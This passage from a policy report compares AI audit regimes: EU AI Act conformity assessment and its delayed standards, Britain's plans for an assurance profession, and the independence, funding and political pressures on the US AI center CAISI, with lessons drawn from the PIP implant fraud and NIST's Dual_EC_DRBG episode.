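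National authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A vendor of hiring software with €10 million in revenue could therefore be fined at most €300,000, though losing access to the European market could hurt it more.

### A hiring model and a face-matching camera

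The hiring model follows a procedure called internal control, which the vendor carries out without any outside party. Under *Annex VI* of the European Union's AI Act, the vendor checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then compares the model's technical documentation with the essential requirements, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation.

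A camera system that searches a stadium crowd for the faces of banned fans counts as remote biometric identification under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the vendor can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or a substitute written by the Commission. Otherwise, the vendor needs a notified body, an organization that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments.

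The vendor may choose any notified body and pays its fee, so the worry about lenient auditors applies here too. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

A notified body reviews the vendor's quality system and the product's documentation. It gets full access to the training and test data, and if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model's internals only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Casper and colleagues, who wanted white-box access for rigorous audits, would presumably find this limit too strict.

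Before the first sale, each vendor needs the following:

| | Hiring model | Stadium camera, without full use of standards |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Vendor writes and checks it | Vendor writes it; notified body assesses it |
| Quality management system | Vendor checks it | Notified body approves it and audits it periodically |
| Outside certificate | None | Valid for up to four years, and renewable |
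| EU declaration of conformity | Vendor signs it | Vendor signs it |
| CE marking | Yes | Yes, with the notified body's number |
| Entry in the EU database | Yes | Yes |

Both products carry the CE marking, and the main visible difference between them is the number beside it. A supermarket chain could therefore easily assume that someone outside the company had tested the hiring model.

A vendor that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment, but changes it planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The hiring model's vendor could therefore describe its six-monthly retraining in advance and avoid a new assessment each time, provided the results stayed within that description.

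The database partly solves the problem that weakened New York City's hiring law. A vendor can exempt a system on the Act's high-risk list by deciding that it poses no significant risk, but the vendor must still document that decision and register the system, so an authority can find it and ask for the reasoning. A 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. The hiring model wouldn't qualify for the exemption, which excludes systems that profile people.

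### Why the rules start late

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the EU did this because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were not ready on time.

The new dates, as listed in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, are:

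- **December 2, 2027,** for systems on the Act's own list, including hiring and biometric systems;
- **August 2, 2028,** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Part of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The committee couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 either, because the Commission ruled that the standard's concept of risk and objectives differ too much from the Act's.

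Members of CEN and CENELEC normally comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry, then hold a formal vote on the revised text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies agreed to skip the formal vote for delayed AI standards if the enquiry went well, and to leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves months, but a flaw that someone has already pointed out could stay in a standard with legal effect.

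EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable on October 14 after its citation in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was more than three years after the Commission's first request.

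EN 18286 changes less for the two vendors here than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests with its claim that "This standard changes everything". It covers how a company is run, so the hiring vendor can now get a presumption of conformity for its quality system but not for the model's accuracy or its training data. The standard also doesn't exempt the stadium camera from needing a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for the system's own requirements. One of these, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May.

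Late standards therefore increase demand for notified bodies, which are in short supply. To ease the shortage, the Omnibus lets bodies already designated under product laws, such as those for medical devices, assess the AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products begin. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act by the end of the period, although a single application can now cover both the AI Act and the product law.

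The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with the two dates as a backstop. The final law has only the dates. Vendors can plan around fixed dates, but if the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, companies will have to comply with the rules without them. A hiring model already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives vendors some reason to launch early.

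### What a notified body has to check

The worst failure of this system involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) described an approved medical gel in its files but filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants when French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which had assessed its quality system since 1997. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

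Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the medical device law as it stood at the time:

- A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to find out.
- Its work was meant to protect patients, but national law decided whether it owed them compensation.

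Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because nothing had shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted in another case that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body. French appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris went further in 2021 and found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The firm maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. The French litigation drew attention to purchasing records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

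A notified body's liability can therefore vary by country even when the facts are the same. But the EU's 2017 medical device regulation did tighten inspections, by requiring notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples.

The AI Act doesn't copy that duty. It requires periodic audits, in which the notified body "may" run additional tests, but it doesn't say that any audit must be unannounced. The omission looks like a mistake, because an AI vendor could do what PIP did by having one model certified and selling another. The notified body could check for this with little effort by recording a digital fingerprint of the certified model and comparing it with a copy obtained from a customer.

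Under the AI Act, notified bodies must carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself, and authorities can fine them for neglecting their duties. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements on the assessing body. Internal control involves no notified body, so an outside firm that the hiring vendor brought in voluntarily wouldn't have to meet the Act's independence and insurance rules for notified bodies. A buyer who sees the firm's report should ask who the firm is and who paid it.

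### Who decides how much bias is acceptable?

Unelected people would decide a question about rights whether JTC 21 set a limit on age gaps or left the limit to vendors. If its standard told vendors to measure the gaps but let each choose its own limit, a vendor could choose five points and still have the presumption of conformity. If the standard set the limit at two points, a private body would have decided how much unequal treatment older applicants must accept.

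Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to disclose which organizations the committee's experts work for, make consultants name their clients, and publish minutes and working documents. The complaint also said that large technology companies dominate the committee's work.

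The Commission replied that it doesn't know the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct discourages participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey is limited evidence because an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties.

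Groups other than industry also have influence. A small-business organization leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a trade union body leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the main consumer group about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. But some of these groups say long processes and high costs still limit their contributions.

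In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission interprets the second ruling as covering only standards it has cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential until the important choices have been made.

The European Ombudsman's inquiry ended on November 25, 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

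The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one after citation. If the standards bodies don't deliver a standard, or their work doesn't adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. A public institution would then set the limit on the age gap, and people would know it was responsible.

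The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, although guidance doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Its caution is understandable, since industry knows the technology and will have to use the rules. But the case for a public decision is stronger on questions such as the permitted age gap. The Commission could set that limit itself and leave the test method to JTC 21.

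### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They need no approval before release, and notified bodies have no role. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to fall in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US laws and bills. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

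The Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice explains one way to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such models. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

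The second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators exist, but a developer could exploit it by advertising unattractive terms. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it does.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has much stronger powers than NIST's AI center. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement began a year later, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. A case could go like this:

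1. The office demands documents and test results from the developer.
2. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the office evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code.
3. The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
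4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is itself a ground for a fine.

The maximum European fine for a developer with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million. Illinois can fine the same company $1 million for a first violation.

The office can therefore insist on an evaluation, while CAISSI has to ask for one, but the office needs staff who can carry it out. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give it enough permanent experts, subject to the EU's budget process. Its workload is also growing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the office's wider enforcement role among the Omnibus's main changes. The office now supervises most AI products built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would normally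 supervise it, while a small vendor that built one on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority.

The Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for assessing products under the office's supervision that need a third-party assessment before sale. A company that put its own general-purpose model into a stadium camera might therefore have to satisfy the Commission rather than a notified body of its choice. Few other provisions in current AI law make a public body the auditor.

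### Britain builds the profession first

The UK has a public institute that tests frontier models, but no general law that makes an assessment a condition of selling AI. Its government is trying to build a private profession of AI auditors. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need, and good practice on what information companies should share with them. Certification or registration of individual auditors could follow. The department also plans an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

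This order has some appeal given the Pentagon's shortage of cybersecurity assessors. Its weakness is the demand for audits, because a British vendor that suspects an age gap in its model can decline to hire an auditor. To sell the same model to a supermarket chain in Ireland after December 2, 2027, the vendor will first have to complete the EU's assessment, though it may be able to do that without an auditor too.

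## Is the US government's AI center independent and large enough?

A public auditor doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, which is its main advantage over Gujarat's private audit firms. But it relies on politicians for its budget and leaders, and sometimes for permission to publish. In the United States, the obvious candidate to audit frontier models is CAISI, the AI center at NIST. It has had three heads since April 2026 and has a budget of about $15 million a year.

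### Who directs the center?

CAISSI formally answers to NIST's director, who answers to the commerce secretary. In a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure American leadership.

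A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a more detailed account from the news site The Information. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but one of The Information's was a White House official who defended the move, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which makes the accounts hard to dismiss as rumors from unhappy former staff.

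Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 gives this argument some support. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested the model days before the government imposed export controls, but its results had little influence on the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar ties, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

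The greater danger is that officials could bury a result they disliked or punish the people who produced it. Several events in 2026 make this more than a theoretical worry:

- In April the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked.
- In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.
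- In June the administration told the center to pause its public reports.
- In July the next director, Chris Fall, left after about three months. The Commerce Department called it a resignation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), while a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, cites reports that the White House forced Fall out.

The center still publishes some evaluations, although the Associated Press story suggests it has stopped. In July it reported on GLM-5.2, and it has published a joint assessment with the British institute of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. All three models are Chinese, but politics may not be the only reason the center has been silent about American ones, because its agreements with their developers keep results confidential.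 Khanna adds that the center has reportedly dropped findings on propaganda from its recent reports on Chinese models.

### Political edits to NIST's guidance

The instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF is a more open form of political influence. NIST quotes the instruction on its website and says a revised version is in progress. It seems not to have released a draft by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the White House asked for the revision.

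The edits might not affect the hiring model much. The AI RMF's measure on fairness and bias isn't explicitly on the list, though an editor could treat it as part of diversity, equity and inclusion. Vendors can already skip the measure, so deleting it would not release them from any requirement. Buyers and auditors would lose the most, because they could no longer cite federal guidance that vendors should test for bias.

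NIST has adopted the president's preferred name for AI much faster. About six weeks after the September order, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI report" on attacks against machine learning systems. The new name doesn't change the advice, but it shows how quickly a political instruction can reach a technical document. Readers can spot edits like these by comparing versions, but they wouldn't know if the center had left a finding unpublished.

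### Can Congress protect an expert agency?

Congress has often tried to shield agencies from politics by making their leaders hard to fire. The Supreme Court weakened that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The decision changes little at CAISI, whose director never had such protection, but it makes it harder for Congress to create an AI commission whose members a president can't replace at will.

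For 40 years, judges generally deferred to an agency's expertise by accepting its reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means.

Suppose Congress let a regulator block any model that poses an "unreasonable risk", and government tests found that a model helped novices complete 12 of 100 laboratory tasks. A court would normally still accept the 12% figure, because it is a finding of fact. But the company might argue that the law doesn't cover risks that arise only after a customer retrains the model. The judge would interpret "unreasonable risk" independently, even if the agency's experts disagreed. Congress can limit this problem by expressly giving the agency the power to define a term.

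The Federation of American Scientists uses these two decisions to argue for its clearinghouse. They are a stronger argument against a public regulator than against a public tester, because a center that only runs tests and writes voluntary guidance rarely has to defend its interpretation of a law in court.

### The NSA and the random-number generator

NIST has already had one serious failure to stay independent of a security agency. In 2006 it published guidance on four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

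The method uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. (Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, and it is practically impossible to work backward from the result to the number.) In simplified form, one step goes like this:

1. The generator holds a secret number, *s*.
2. It calculates *s*Q and publishes most of one coordinate as its "random" output.
3. It calculates *s*P and uses one coordinate of that as its next secret number.

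If P and Q have no known relationship, an outsider who sees the output can't find the next secret. But whoever chose the points could have picked a number *e* and set P = *e*Q. That person could reconstruct *s*Q from the output, with some guessing for the missing digits, and multiply it by *e*:

*e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P.

This gives the next secret number and therefore all later output. An eavesdropper could then work out encryption keys made with the generator.

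The NSA supplied the points that NIST published. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had built it deliberately, and nobody outside the NSA can prove that the agency knows *e*. NIST didn't advise against using the method until September 2013, after The New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST removed the method the next year.

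In 2014, an outside panel reviewed NIST's cryptography work and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. In 2016, NIST published a formal process for its cryptographic standards, with commitments to openness and public comment. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

NIST had run open competitions before Dual_EC_DRBG, and it ran another to choose encryption methods that should resist quantum computers. Anyone could attack the candidates, and in 2022 outside researchers used ordinary computers to break two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, before NIST had standardized either. NIST published the first standards from the competition in 2024.

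The June 2026 order on frontier AI gives the NSA a similar position of trust with less outside scrutiny. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method, but outsiders can't examine the order's benchmark this way because it is classified. The NSA might also have mixed motives, since a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for spying as well as defense.

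These concerns don't justify excluding the NSA, which has rare expertise in hacking. In a June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the center publish its research where possible (Budd, 2026). The 2014 panel advised NIST to have enough experts of its own to tell when the NSA is wrong, and that advice still seems right for AI.

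### Ties to AI companies

Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. Burns came from Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Excluding such people would make the center much less competent. Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and usually bar them for a year from matters involving a recent employer. These rules can't prevent subtler influences, such as loyalty to former colleagues or the hope of a well-paid job after government.

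The center also works with industry through the NIST AI Consortium, which had more than 290 member organizations in March 2026, according to NIST. When the consortium began in 2024, it included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with universities and nonprofits. With so many members, no single company is likely to control its work, but a company with dozens of specialists can contribute more to a discussion of test methods than a small nonprofit can.

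Voluntary access worries me more than consortium membership. A developer that disliked the center's findings could share its next model later, or with more safeguards switched on. The center therefore has the same reason to be tactful as the private assessors that companies host.

The center's mission also weakens its independence. The first focus area in NIST's March presentation was supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy, and a finding that kept an American model off the market would work against that goal. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department for this reason, according to Transformer. One option is the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise, but its supercomputing agreement with AI companies could create another conflict of interest.

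### Money and staff

Reports of the center's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. Unless Congress replaces that money, the center's budget will shrink when the loan runs out.

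CAISSI seems not to publish a regular headcount. As a rough guide, suppose each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and the center spends nothing on computing:

| Source of money | Amount per year | Status | Staff it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation alone | Up to $10 million | In force | 33 |
| Appropriation and loan | About $15 million | In force | 50 |
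| House bill to codify the center, H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved in committee | 67 |
| Proposed amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Withdrawn | 333 |

Only the last sum could pay for the hundreds of auditing staff that Stein and colleagues thought a public body might need. In practice, each sum would pay for fewer staff, because testing frontier models also requires a lot of computing power. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

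The center's staffing was already unstable in 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February, and news outlets reported soon afterward that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. The center was especially exposed to these cuts because it was barely a year old, although it is unclear how many people it lost.

Federal pay makes it hard for the center to replace experts who leave. Ordinary federal salaries are mostly capped at about $200,000, while a leading AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. H.R. 9363 would let the center pay some experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. That would help recruit people who want to do public service, but it wouldn't match a serious offer from industry.

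Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press puts the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, but doesn't count the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year. Based on Transformer's figures, the institute may spend almost twice as much per employee as CAISI, which could pay for more computing as well as better salaries.

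The extra money may have improved the British institute's results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. This comparison could be unfair to the American center, because its findings may be classified or the companies may have agreed not to publish them.

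### What the House bill would change

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a June 16 draft of H.R. 9363, would give the center a statutory charter. A commerce secretary can currently rename or redirect it without asking Congress. The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, but by mid-September it had not reached the House floor, Saxena reported.

The bill would keep the center inside NIST and legally require it to measure AI risks and evaluate American and foreign models. The director would have a right to join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access might have given the center's tests more influence during the Fable 5 dispute.

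A charter would make the center harder to abolish, as Transformer argues, but this one would not have prevented most of the events of 2026:

- **Leadership:** The director has no fixed term, so the government could fire the next Burns just as quickly.
- **Publication:** The director "may" publish evaluations. An official who wanted to suppress one could simply tell the director not to publish it.
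- **Access:** Testing agreements remain voluntary, and the center gets no enforcement powers.
- **Lifespan:** The section expires after five years.

The draft also caps special expert appointments at 15. The cap could literally apply to every employee appointed under that subsection, but Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, described it as a limit on technical experts. Obernolte offered amendments to remove the cap and raise the budget to $100 million, then withdrew both because the right numbers weren't yet clear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher budget.

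A fixed term for the director seems worth adding, but it would give limited protection, since presidents can fire FBI directors despite their ten-year terms. After *Slaughter*, a ban on firing the director without good cause might not survive in court, although Congress could defend it more easily for someone who only tests models than for someone who can block them. A duty to send Congress written reasons for a dismissal would be a more modest safeguard, which wouldn't save the director's job but would make a political firing more embarrassing.

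### Safeguards that don't depend on the director

A publication rule would probably do more. Congress could require the center to publish its test plan before an evaluation and a summary of the results within, say, 60 days. Officials could withhold details that would help attackers, but they would have to say so and give a reason. The center already takes public comments on its draft methods.

Congress could also use its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president can't fire GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. GAO could check each year whether the center had changed, delayed or dropped any findings after contact with the White House. It would need more AI specialists, and probably a new law to get records from private developers. GAO is better suited to checking the center's work than to replacing it, because it couldn't take over licensing or block a model.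 The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom only Congress can remove may not carry out the law.

Using several auditors for the same model would make it harder for one government office to hide a problem. Suppose each of three testers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw or keeping quiet about it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is about 3%. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that auditors can cooperate in this way when anyone can download the model. For unreleased American models, the failures might not be independent. If the White House can delay the British institute's access, as it reportedly tried to do in September, one decision could affect two testers. At least one auditor should have a legal right of access that the White House can't revoke.

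State attorneys general could provide enforcement that doesn't depend on the federal government. Most are elected, and a president can't fire any of them. If the center found a serious flaw and the commerce secretary ignored it, California's attorney general could still sue a developer that had broken its own published safety framework. The three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would allow this because they don't override stronger state laws.

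State officials would still need evidence, and H.R. 9363 could make it harder to get. The June draft bars any government, including a state, from regulating an activity using related information that a developer gives the center. Developers would probably share less without some such protection. But the draft is unclear about whether the ban covers the center's own test results, so a developer could argue that a state can't use a damaging result because the developer supplied the model. Congress could fix this by protecting trade secrets while letting attorneys general use the center's findings.
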